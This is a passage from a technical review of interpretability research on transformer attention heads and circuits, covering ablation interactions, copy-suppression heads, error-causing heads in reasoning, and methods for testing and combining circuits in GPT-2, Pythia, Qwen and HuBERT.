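| a name not in the sequence | loses 3 | loses 2 | loses 5 |

The effects add in both rows. Adhikari didn't test this by ablating the heads singly and together, but the architecture guarantees it. Both heads read only the embeddings, and the logits are a plain sum, so the effects on any fixed logit difference must add for any fixed replacement values. This holds even though the real heads divide the work less neatly than the invented ones.

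The same task can also produce a strong interaction. Adhikari trained a model with two layers and one head per layer. It performed about as well, but its second head depended heavily on the first. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, removing it from the values by about 93, and removing it from the keys by about 27.

### Heads in the same layer

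All heads in a layer read the residual stream as it stood before any of them wrote to it. One head can therefore change another's queries, keys or values only if it is in an earlier layer. Of the 20,592 ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, 9,504 meet this condition.

This rule limits how backups can work. The three primary heads in GPT-2 small are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and the backups are spread over layers 9 to 11. A backup in layer 9 receives the same input whether or not the primary heads are present, so its output can't change. Its direct contribution can grow only if the final normalisation scales that output up, although ablating it may reduce performance more when the primary heads are absent, because later components behave differently.

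Heads in the same layer can still have effects that don't add, since later components read the outputs of both. Two heads might, for example, push the same neuron over its threshold. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, describe a possible case in Gemma-2-9B-it. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, and called two heads in layer 22, L22H3 and L22H9, synergistic because ablating both did much more damage than ablating either alone. But two heads with additive effects of 1.0 and 0.8 would together cause 1.8, which is also much more than either alone, so showing an interaction requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects.

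Jain and colleagues call another group of heads redundant because ablating a second head added little damage, and they suggest that the heads compensate for one another. But if two heads compensated only for each other, we would expect ablating the second to add much more damage, because it would remove the backup for the first. Little additional damage fits better with two heads on the same path, or with a third component that can compensate for both. Ablating larger groups would help separate these possibilities.

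A head and a feed-forward neuron in the same layer are different. In GPT-2, the feed-forward block reads the stream after the heads have written to it, so a head can affect the neurons of its own layer. In Pythia models the two run in parallel and this route doesn't exist. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a formula for the GPT-2 arrangement. Let $r$ be the stream after the heads have written, $\eta$ the part that an ablated head had written, and $g$ the feed-forward block together with its normalisation. A prediction that keeps the block's output fixed is wrong by

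$$g(r - \eta) - g(r)$$

which is simply the change in the block's output. If the researcher also ablates the whole feed-forward block, the error is zero, because the block can no longer respond.

This use of "interaction" differs from $I(A,B)$. In the earlier example, a head adds 1.0 directly and supplies 0.5 of the 1.2 contributed by a later component. If that component is the feed-forward block, ablating both removes 2.2, exactly the sum of their direct contributions, so Khemais's interaction is zero. But ablating the head alone removes 1.5 and ablating the block alone removes 1.2, so $I(A,B)$ is −0.5. A reported interaction is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which sum was compared with the joint effect.

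Most components that researchers ablate together are in different layers, where the total error also includes a term that the single-layer formula doesn't cover. Khemais derives an exact expression for this term for two layers but doesn't show that it is small. In tests on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, three of five examples had a measurable interaction, all at pairs of layers that the formula doesn't cover.

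### Interactions that come from the measurement

Some measures show an interaction even when the effects on the logits add exactly. The four-head example showed this for accuracy. It also happens with KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and ablating either of two heads shifts the difference between their logits by 0.2 in the same direction. Each ablation gives a divergence of 0.0050. Ablating both heads shifts the difference by 0.4 and gives a divergence of 0.0199, about four times as much. A researcher who added the two separate divergences would attribute about half the joint effect to interaction. If the two shifts were in opposite directions, they would cancel, so the joint divergence would be zero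 and the interaction would appear negative.

The measure $V$ is also quadratic, but conditional co-ablation avoids this problem by comparing two effects of the same head. If the logit effects add, the head changes the logits by the same amount before and after removing $S$, so the two values of $V$ are equal and the growth is zero.

When some heads are ablated, normalisation rescales whatever remains. This can create a real interaction in the logits that reveals little about how mechanisms work together. Gong and colleagues tested for this by recording the normalisation scales in the intact model and reusing them in the ablated runs. With the scales fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling accounted for roughly a fifth of it. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, and the ROC-AUC for identifying the backups rose from 0.941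 to 0.983, so rescaling had made them harder to find.

The measured interaction also depends on the replacement value. In the earlier example, a neuron needs 0.7 from each of two heads to pass its threshold, and zero ablation gives an interaction of −0.4. If both heads supply 0.7 on every input, mean ablation replaces each output with the same 0.7, so nothing changes and the interaction is zero.

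Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with four kinds of replacement. Ranking heads by growth in effect scored between 0.941 with zeros and 0.974 with means, while ranking them by their single effects in the intact model scored between 0.603 and 0.753. The ranking of the backups is therefore stable, but this doesn't show that the excess of 0.63 in the joint effect would be the same size under mean ablation. For random replacements, they drew one value per head and used it both before and after removing the primary heads. Drawing a new value each time would have changed a head's measured effect even if its role had stayed the same, and that change would have looked like an interaction.

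## Separating a harmful mechanism from the one that suppresses it

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head L10H7 in GPT-2 small improves the model's predictions overall on ordinary web text, by counteracting other components that would otherwise repeat earlier words too readily. On the indirect object task, the same head looks faulty because its direct contribution lowers the correct name's logit. A researcher who ablated it for that reason could cause errors on other text, where those components would no longer be counteracted.

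### How one head restrains copying

McDougall and colleagues call the head's main role copy suppression. It works in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love", because its query reflects the current prediction.
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" win.

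The head's weights show both parts of this behaviour. In a simplified setting, for 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the head attended more to the token than to any other when the model was predicting it. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

To see how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers mean-ablated everything it did except these two behaviours. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model in that version, and $D_{\text{none}}$ is the divergence after ablating the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

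$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{none}}} = 76.9\%$$

The account doesn't predict how strongly the head will act on a given text.

L10H7 lowers the logits of copied tokens whether or not they are correct. In the indirect object task, the right answer is a name from earlier in the sentence, so copying is correct and the head hurts performance. Whether such a head is sound depends on its effect across the whole range of inputs. The same is true of the sign-matching heads in bracket classifiers.

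### What the four ablations predict

Suppose a copier promotes a wrong token and a suppressor lowers it. The copier subtracts 3.0 from the margin against the copied token, the suppressor adds 2.5, and the rest of the model adds 1.0. The suppressor may respond to the copier and output nothing when the copier is inactive, or it may lower the token by the same amount whether or not the copier is active. The table gives the margins.

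| | Copier running | Copier ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppressor running** | 0.5 | 1.0 if it responds to the copier, 3.5 if it doesn't |
| **Suppressor ablated** | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The hypotheses predict different results in only one condition. Under both, ablating the suppressor alone makes the model err, so that test can't distinguish them. If the suppressor responds to the copier, ablating the copier raises the margin by 0.5, ablating the suppressor lowers it by 2.5, and ablating both raises it by 0.5. With $E$ defined as the decrease in margin, the ablation interaction, $E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$, is −0.5 − (−0.5) − 2.5 = −2.5. If the suppressor doesn't respond to the copier, the two effects add and the interaction is zero.

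When the copied token is correct, both contributions change sign. Ablating the suppressor head then raises the margin by 2.5, so someone who tested only these prompts would conclude that the head is faulty.

The table can't show which mechanism changes the other. Suppose the suppressor sits in an earlier layer and draws the copier's attention away from the token, which reduces the copier's contribution from −3.0 to −0.5. All four margins would be the same if the suppressor instead responded to the copier. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to ablate the suppressor and check whether the copier's direct contribution changes.

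In GPT-2 small, the suppressors are in late layers and respond to copying. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the heads that copy the correct name, and measured how much each later head's direct contribution shifted towards that name. L10H7 and another suppressor, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total shift. These two heads had stopped suppressing the name, whereas backup heads had begun to copy it.

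The two suppressors also compensate for each other. Without L10H7, the copied token is still strongly predicted when L11H10 reads the stream, so L11H10 suppresses that token more. A test based on the table should therefore treat the two as a single suppressor.

### False statements in the prompt

L10H7 is also central to a dispute over how models handle false statements. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied how recall and copying compete in prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can recall "English" from training or copy "Indonesian" from the prompt. They found heads that favoured the true answer, including L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small, and suggested that these heads suppress the copying of counterfactual tokens, the false answers given in the prompt. But heads that suppress all copying would have the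 same effect on these prompts.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They used 10,000 prompts per model, all built on facts the model could complete correctly when the false statement was left out of the prompt. They multiplied the attention that the chosen heads paid to the stated answer by a factor $\alpha$. Because these heads suppress the token they attend to, a larger $\alpha$ should suppress the stated answer more.

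In GPT-2 small, this raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 at $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 100$ the number fell to 70, as the model began to produce other tokens. Changing random heads in the same layers had little effect at factors up to 10, so the improvement depended on which heads the researchers chose.

They then replaced the false statement with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. If the heads suppress only counterfactual tokens, strengthening them should not lower accuracy here. But GPT-2 small's accuracy fell below 90% at $\alpha = 5$ and below 70% at $\alpha = 10$. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at $\alpha = 10$, mostly producing "the" or "also" in place of the answer.

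Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that the heads act only on false answers, but it doesn't show that they suppress true and false answers equally. When the statement is true, recall and copying support the same token, so that token probably has a larger margin and the same amount of suppression changes fewer answers. A more direct test would compare how far the unmodified heads lower the stated answer's logit when the statement is true and when it is false.

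Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the prompts given to GPT-2 small, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Camry. At $\alpha = 10$, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. Suppressing one copied token may often have led the model to copy another. In Pythia-6.9B the gap was much smaller, and on prompts where the name didn't contain the answer, the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

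The strength of copying also varied with the wording. Without intervention, GPT-2 small gave between 10 and 412 true answers when the statement and the question used the same sentence pattern, and between 259 and 2,186 when the patterns differed. A fixed suppressor could therefore be strong enough for one wording and too weak for another.

Averages across topics can also hide a head's role. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average contribution to the difference between the two answers' logits was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so anyone ranking heads by their average contribution would have dismissed it as irrelevant.

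### When copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues speculated that heads like L10H7 may form to restrain naive copying by earlier heads, and proposed testing this on versions of a model saved during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced both mechanisms through training in Pythia models on the indirect object task. They compared only the two names in each sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

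All three main models fell below chance early in training, preferring the repeated name to the correct one, and later recovered. The released Pythia-160M model reached its lowest accuracy, 32%, at step 2,000 of 143,000. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine other training runs of the same model also fell below chance.

This was a reversal in the ranking of two names, and the model rarely produced either. At Pythia-160M's low point, its top token was neither name on 98.7% of prompts. The repeated name had an average probability of 2.4%, and the correct name had 1.2%.

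Dahiya and Blondin used three interventions to find the cause. The first tested whether certain heads were harmful. Using separate prompts, they selected heads whose replacement helped the correct name (21 in Pythia-160M, 17 in Pythia-410M and 22 in Pythia-1B). They then replaced each head's output at the last position with its average output on prompts where no name was repeated. The average covered many names and both orders, since an output from a single prompt could have inserted a competing name.

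Intervening on the selected heads raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's in every model. In Pythia-160M, the difference rose by 1.092 on one set of test prompts, while the same intervention on each of 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. The result shows that the selected heads' response to the prompt favours the wrong name, but not that they copy it.

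The second intervention tested whether the selected heads copy the name from the first subject position. The researchers took a prompt with the same name in both subject positions and replaced only these heads' value vectors at the first position with those from a prompt that had a different name there. If the heads only boosted whichever name was repeated, this shouldn't make them boost the substituted name instead. In Pythia-160M, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. The other models changed in the same directions, so the heads carry the name's identity from the earlier position.

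The third intervention tested whether the early model lacked something it learned later. The researchers searched the fully trained model for the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. In Pythia-160M this was L8H9, which put 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowered that name's logit by 6.22. At the low point in training, it had put less than 1% of its attention there and lowered the logit by only 0.03.

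They copied the mature head's query, key, value and output weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The head then computed its output from the early model's own residual stream. The table shows how the first and third interventions changed the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name. The effects of replacing outputs were measured on a separate set of prompts.

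| Model | Difference at low point | Change from replacing copiers' outputs | Change from transplanting suppressor | Difference at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.804 | +1.602 | 3.790 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +0.285 | +2.578 | 3.093 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.381 | +1.527 | 3.226 |

The transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the mature model, while transplanting eight random heads closed at most 11%. Replacing the copiers' outputs had smaller effects. In the two larger models, these effects were smaller than the initial deficit, so the selected heads probably don't account for the whole error in those models.

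If a mechanism works but is outweighed by others, amplifying it should help. Multiplying the immature L8H9's output by 16 moved the difference only from −0.753 to −0.535 and raised accuracy only from 32% to 36%. The head had not yet learned to suppress the repeated name, so a method such as RASteer, which only amplifies existing outputs, could have gained little from it.

The researchers also tested whether repetition itself gave the name an extra boost. Let $z_{ab}$ be a name's logit, with $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 if the name appears at the first and second subject positions respectively, and 0 otherwise. The interaction is

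$$I = z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$$

This formula measures the effect of adding mentions, not of ablating components, so its sign is the reverse of an ablation interaction's. A boost for matching names would make it positive. It was negative in every model (−1.052 in Pythia-160M, for example), so two mentions raised the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. One reason could be that a head's attention weights sum to one, so two mentions must share its attention. These are effects of words in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the copying and suppressing heads have additive effects.

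The experiments don't establish whether the suppressor responds to copying or to the repeated name itself. A researcher could test this by transplanting the suppressor, then also replacing the copiers' outputs, to fill in all four cells of the earlier table. The order in which copying and suppression develop also doesn't show that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that testing this would require changing how copying develops during training.

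The roles of the copying heads also changed during training. In the mature models, replacing their outputs no longer consistently helped, and in the released Pythia-160M model the same heads eventually became useful. Whether a head is harmful therefore depends on the stage of training as well as the inputs.

### Errors in long chains of reasoning

The same question arises when a model works through a problem in writing. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied problems that become longer without requiring new skills. In one, a coin starts heads up, and as many as 50 people take turns either flipping it or leaving it alone. The model writes down each person's action and the coin's new state. With 50 people, 78.6% of the errors came from writing the wrong name.

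The researchers focused on the tokens where such errors usually occur and looked for two kinds of head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Answer-writing heads put information about the next token directly into the residual stream. To find them, the researchers subtracted each head's output from the stream at that head's layer and used the logit lens to measure the proportional fall in the predicted token's probability. Six of the top ten heads were the same for correct and wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, two of the leading heads still ranked both the wrong and the correct token highly.

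Processing heads affect the answer through later components. The researchers found them by zero-ablating each head at every position and measuring how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. They set aside a few heads that the model needed for any sensible prediction. Among the rest, the heads that supported wrong predictions, which they called erroneous processing heads, were almost entirely different from those that supported correct ones.

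Zhaoyi Li and colleagues ablated four erroneous processing heads one at a time. On prompts the model had got wrong, each ablation raised the correct token's average probability by about 0.6. When the researchers then identified the heads that supported the now-correct predictions, 14 of the top 15 were also in the top 15 for predictions that had been correct from the start. They conclude that the model contains a correct mechanism which the erroneous heads suppress.

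The large rise in probability doesn't establish suppression, because it could also occur if the erroneous heads had only outweighed the correct mechanism. In the earlier four-head example, ablating the three faulty heads raised the correct token's probability from 40% to 88%, although no head changed another's output. We would also expect the overlap between the two lists of heads if the correct mechanism had been working normally all along and had only been outweighed.

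Changes in the answer-writing heads are better evidence that one component alters another's computation. After the researchers ablated head 7 of the first layer, two of these later heads favoured the correct token more and the wrong one less. But the later heads may have only lost a signal for the wrong token, with no recovery in the mechanism for the correct one. To help separate these explanations, researchers could take the examples the model originally got wrong and ablate the correct processing heads before and after removing an erroneous head. The correct heads' effect on the correct token's logit should grow after the removal if they had been suppressed, and stay about the same if they had only been outweighed.

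The researchers also turned the ablations into a method for correcting errors as a model generates text. When the model's uncertainty about a token is unusually high, a small trained classifier picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method ablates each head separately and takes a majority vote on the token. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks, including for a version that is given the exact locations of the errors.

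| Model | Unchanged | With correction | With correction and known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Forbidding the model's first choice and sampling another token barely helped on the coin problem and substantially hurt performance on two other tasks. The ablations must therefore do more than rule out one wrong token. However, they did not improve LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy in multiplying large numbers, which stayed at 0% even when the method was given the error locations.

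## Checking that two circuits are distinct, and combining them

Zhaoyi Li and colleagues found almost entirely different processing heads behind right and wrong predictions. Such a difference doesn't by itself show that a model contains two mechanisms, because two circuits can have different parts and still compute the same thing, and a search for circuits may return only one of several that would have worked equally well.

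### Several correct circuits in one network

Suppose a network should answer "true" when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is on. Its four neurons each output 1 or 0. The OR neuron outputs 1 if at least one input is on, the AND neuron if both are, the A-only neuron if only A is, and the B-only neuron if only B is. The network subtracts the AND neuron's output from the sum of the other three and answers "true" if the total is above 0.5. The table gives the totals when some neurons are set to zero.

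| Neurons kept | One input on | Both on | Neither on | All answers right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| OR, AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A-only, B-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| OR, A-only, B-only | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Of the 15 possible sets of neurons, six make no errors. Two of these six would make errors if any neuron were removed: OR with AND, and A-only with B-only. These two circuits share no neurons and work differently, and both are active in the full network. If the network had instead contained two copies of the first pair, a researcher would again have found two separate circuits that make no errors, but both would perform the same computation. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases. It is also an open question whether the nearly disjoint sets of heads that each repaired Pythia-6.9b work differently or duplicate one computation.

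Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small feed-forward networks trained on Boolean functions for valid explanations. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the search found multiple error-free circuits, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched a network's internal values. The number of valid explanations increased greatly with network size.

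### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a pure copying task, in which a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training text, and matched the bands for word length. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The rule is the same in every condition, so there is no obvious reason for a model to need different mechanisms.

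The search for circuits used ACDC, an automatic method that tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, here one without the repetition, and deletes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. Each deletion affects later measurements, so when either of two routes would do, a small difference between prompts can decide which one is kept. Three runs in each condition, with new words each time, gave 75 circuits.

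The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were larger. In every model, two circuits from the same band also shared more connections than two from different bands, but the difference was small. In Pythia-1.4b, shared connections made up 38.5% of all those in either circuit for pairs from the same band and 36.6% for pairs from different bands.

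The circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, average accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others. The gap in the other models was 2 or 3 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but there is no reliable evidence that they differ in what they compute.

Repeated runs on the same band support this reading. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from a band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. A connection that appears in one circuit may therefore reflect the search more than the model. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

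Two of the other tests are weaker than they look. In one, the researchers started from the connections common to all five conditions (the common core) and added those they describe as specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. In all five models, however, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. Either adding the band-specific connections works as well as adding every connection outside the core, or the test did add every connection outside the core and so only repeats the comparison of whole circuits.

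The other test swapped the residual vector at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band gave almost the same result. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. By then, the vector may contain little besides the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had computed that answer by a different mechanism.

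The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, either. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Results from a second task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are", fit that explanation, since the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

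### A control with two known routes

To check that their test could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads in the layers after the first impaired copying but not recall from the table, while ablating the feed-forward blocks in the same layers impaired recall but not copying.

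The same search then gave very different results. Circuits overlapped by 79% within a rule and 21% between rules, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes alone. Circuits for one rule scored about 58% on two-choice questions for the other. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

This shows that the method can recognise two mechanisms that use largely separate components, but not that it can recognise two that share most of their connections, as sound and faulty bracket mechanisms might. The search also keeps or deletes a connection at all token positions at once, so it can't separate two computations that use the same connection at different positions.

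### Four strategies with four circuits

Small transformers can also learn distinct circuits without a cue. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and they varied the number of chains in the training set. To predict the next state, a model can either count what happens in the sequence or recognise which training chain produced it and recall that chain's probabilities. The table describes the circuits the researchers traced.

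| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Count states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first feed-forward block turns the average into a prediction. |
| Count pairs | The two attention layers form an induction head, which reads what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. |
| Recognise the chain from its states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence. The feed-forward blocks combine the average with the current state to recall the chain's probabilities. |
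| Recognise the chain from its pairs | The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second feed-forward block combines the average with the current state. |

The last circuit has to encode pairs nonlinearly. If the code for a pair were the sum of one vector for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred and would contain no information about pairs.

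Gibson and colleagues tested which connections a model needed by mean-ablating each one and measuring the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. They tested whether a circuit was sufficient by restricting the model to that circuit. The restricted models kept much of their performance, but only after minor alterations to the circuits. The necessity test can miss connections that compensate for each other's removal, because it ablates only one connection at a time.

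The models' behavior is also evidence that the mechanisms are distinct. Counting works on chains that a model has never seen, while recognition fails on them, so the strategies make different predictions. The researchers also took the averaged code from a sequence from one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain, as we would expect if it uses that code to identify the chain.

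Even here, different circuits can produce the same behaviour. The researchers ruled out the circuit for counting pairs by forcing the second attention layer to attend equally to everything. Models with a wide enough residual stream could still learn to generalise from pairs by using the averaged code instead.

The four circuits mostly belong to different models or different stages of training, so they aren't evidence of four mechanisms that compete within one run. Gibson and colleagues did find competition during training. They describe it with a mixture of two predictions:

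$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises the weight $\vartheta$ if circuit $a$ gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit $b$. As $\vartheta$ rises, circuit $b$ receives a weaker training signal and improves more slowly, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models went from counting states to recognising chains, but with more, they learned to count pairs first. Slowing only the circuit for counting pairs roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the model the identity of each chain, which speeds up recognition, raised it about tenfold. Both results fit a race between circuits. A circuit that loses this race differs from an outweighed mechanism, which is present and working, because it never fully forms.

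### What a union of two circuits restores

If two circuits are distinct, we can run them together to see what happens. Researchers usually write a circuit as a mask, with a 1 for each part of the model they keep and a 0 for each part they ablate. The union of two masks keeps every part that either mask keeps.

If the masks cover components, the union also restores connections that neither circuit was tested with. Suppose one circuit consists of heads A and B, and the other of heads C and D in later layers. In the union, C and D can read the outputs of A and B. Masks over individual connections avoid this, but their union still creates new paths, because a connection from one circuit can feed into a connection from the other.

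Restored connections can improve or reduce accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and then switched on every other outgoing connection from the same components, which raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. In the four-neuron network, A-only and B-only together make no errors. If we add a circuit from another task that uses the OR neuron but not the AND neuron, the network wrongly answers "true" when both inputs are on. A-only and B-only still output exactly what they did before, but the OR neuron outweighs them. In a deeper network, the union could also change what they compute.

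### Combining string-editing circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested unions of circuits in a 58-million-parameter model they had trained to edit strings. Its operations included copying a string, reversing it, writing it twice ("repeat"), swapping its first and last symbols, and writing its last symbol an extra time ("echo"). For each of ten operations, they found a circuit by training a mask over the model's individual activations and replacing the excluded activations with their averages. Each circuit closely matched the full model on its own operation.

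Overlap was a poor guide to function here too. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most pairs, but did comparatively badly on other operations. Similar outputs could also inflate a circuit's score. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. When Mondorf and colleagues counted only the symbols on which copying and swapping differ, the score fell to 0.01.

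The unions both gained and lost abilities:

| Union | Operation tested | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | echo | fails | fails | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The last row shows that a circuit can remain entirely in place and still lose half its accuracy. The swapping circuit's activations may have outweighed it or changed its inputs. The union also takes its replacement averages from only one of the two operations, which could explain part of the loss.

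Mondorf and colleagues see the gain on echo as a sign that circuits can combine into new abilities. The gain could also arise because the full model can already echo, and every activation that a union restores brings it closer to the full model. Replacing the activations that the reversing circuit adds to the repeat circuit with the same number of randomly chosen ones would show whether the gain depends on the reversing circuit.

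### Merging phoneme classifiers

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) worked with many more circuits. They cut one out of HuBERT, a transformer that encodes speech, for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether its phoneme occurs in a recorded syllable. To combine two circuits, they choose the phoneme whose score exceeds its own threshold by more, or "other" if neither score exceeds its threshold.

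Taking the plain union of two vowel circuits made this classifier substantially worse than running them separately. Wei and colleagues show the loss for every pair of vowels in a heatmap but don't give an average. They propose two causes:

- Unequal density: some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the union behaves like the denser circuit.
- Interference: a weight or connection that one circuit needs can harm the other, even when their densities match.

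To correct for density, they scale each circuit's mask in each part of the model by

$$\sigma_i = \frac{t}{d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the circuit's density there and $t$ is the geometric mean of all the circuits' densities. With densities of 2% and 18%, $t$ is 6%, so the sparse circuit's mask is multiplied by 3 and the dense one's by a third.

To limit interference, Wei and colleagues merged the circuits one part at a time, where a part is a weight matrix, a bias vector or the set of connections into one component. They accepted a merger only if every phoneme's F1 score stayed within 0.02 of its unmerged value. This brought pairs of vowels back to about their original performance. They compared only the plain union, the separate circuits and the complete procedure, so we don't know how much each correction contributed. That the selective mergers succeeded is consistent with interference, but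 doesn't show whether the circuits outweighed one another or changed one another's computation.

For larger groups, they merge circuits in pairs, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. If a merger fails at one level, the phonemes keep whatever they already shared at lower levels. The order matters for accuracy on the 15 vowels:

| How the circuits were merged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not merged | 82.3% |
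| One vowel added at a time | 77.9% |
| In pairs, then fours, and so on | 81.8% |
| Most similar first | 82.2% |

Finally, they built a classifier for whole syllables, in which the merged circuits identify the two phonemes and a further circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. Its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.0% using unmerged circuits. Almost all the parts (99.5%) were shared by at least some phonemes, but only 30.3% were shared by all of them. The phonemes presumably still need separate runs of the model wherever their masks differ, so this isn't a test of 39 mechanisms in one residual stream. The ability to transcribe syllables comes from the step that puts the phonemes in order, not from merging, since the unmerged circuits have it too.

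HuBERT has attention heads, feed-forward blocks and a residual stream, so the union of two of its circuits can create new paths, as in a language model. But its circuits feed separate yes-or-no classifiers, each with its own threshold, whereas bracket mechanisms raise and lower the logits of tokens that compete directly. The phoneme results therefore show that a plain union can fail in a transformer, but give little evidence of how often it would fail in a small language model. Wei and colleagues cite a more closely related experiment, in which the plain union of two GPT-2 circuits for different tasks largely preserved performance on both.

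## Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserves. A circuit can do well by that standard but leave out whatever causes the model's errors, so it answers correctly where the model fails. In the earlier four-head example, a circuit that keeps only the sound head and replaces the others with zeros has a margin of 2.0 and answers correctly, while the model has a margin of −0.4 and fails.

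In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits reproduce the errors of real models. On the indirect object task, the circuits they tested gave the model's answer on nearly every prompt the model got right, but mostly gave the correct name on prompts it got wrong.

### How an average can hide errors

Faithfulness scores are usually averages over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues use a common version:

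$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\emptyset}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\emptyset}$$

Here $\bar{m}_M$ is the model's average margin, $\bar{m}_C$ is the circuit's, and $\bar{m}_\emptyset$ is the average margin with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's average margin equals the model's.

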